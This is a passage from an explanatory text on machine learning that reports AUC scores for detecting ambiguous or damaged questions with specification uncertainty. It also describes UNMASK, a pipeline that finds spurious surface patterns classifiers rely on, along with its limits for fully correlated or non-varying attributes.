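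Vashurin and colleagues tested how well each part identifies unclear questions. One test used 1,000 pairs of a complete question and a damaged version of it, and the other used 1,141 ambiguous questions and 830 clear ones. The scores are AUCs, and the ranges cover two small Gemma models and a group of different models.

| Measure | Damaged questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Specification uncertainty | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 |
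| Residual uncertainty | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.52–0.53 | 0.44–0.55 |
| Ordinary total uncertainty, without clarifications | 0.73–0.78 | 0.49–0.50 |

Specification uncertainty was the best guide in both tests. For damaged questions, it was only slightly better than ordinary uncertainty, which takes less work to compute. For ambiguous questions, ordinary uncertainty was no better than guessing. Specification uncertainty scored 0.60 to 0.67, which would still lead a model to ask many unnecessary clarifying questions and miss many useful ones.

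These tests concern unclear questions, not training examples that fit several rules. A prompt with ambiguous examples might work the same way, with "label by the face" and "label by the word" as its two possible meanings, but researchers would have to test whether models identify both.

### Attributes that nobody has listed

A developer must notice which attributes match before collecting mixed images, reweighting them or describing the right rule. UNMASK automates part of this search for text. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern. UNMASK uses statistical tests to keep only the patterns associated with a label. It then compares the classifier's answers on two groups of texts: those that have the pattern but not the associated label, and those that lack the pattern. Finally,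 a language model edits the pattern out of some texts without changing their meaning, to test whether the classifier's probabilities change.

In the sentence-pair data, ten patterns passed the statistical tests, including negation words and overlapping vocabulary. BERT relied on nine of them and a related model, RoBERTa, on six. Neither model used one pattern that was very strongly associated with its label, so a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a network uses it. In the toxic comments, the pipeline found words for six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had marked, missing "male" and "female", although it had no access to the annotations.

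Its makers acknowledge that it can find only patterns a program can check, so it misses topic, style and other subtle properties. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

Complete correlation is a more serious problem. Suppose the pipeline received written descriptions of the faces and words. "The word is HAPPY" would be true of every positive example, and an optional filter removes patterns this common in a class because they look like part of the class's definition. With the filter off, the next step would need negative examples that contain HAPPY, and there are none. Editing HAPPY to SAD could still show whether the classifier uses the word, but the pipeline accepts an edit only if the correct label stays the same. The examples don't settle whether it does, so the language model that checks the edits would have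 to rely on its own interpretation of the task.

An attribute that never varies is even harder to find. If every training photograph was taken indoors, "indoors" is equally common in both classes, so a test for association with the label can't detect it. Comparing the training photographs with unlabelled target photographs could reveal the difference. If no target photographs exist yet, someone who knows where people will use the program has to point out that some photographs will be taken outdoors.
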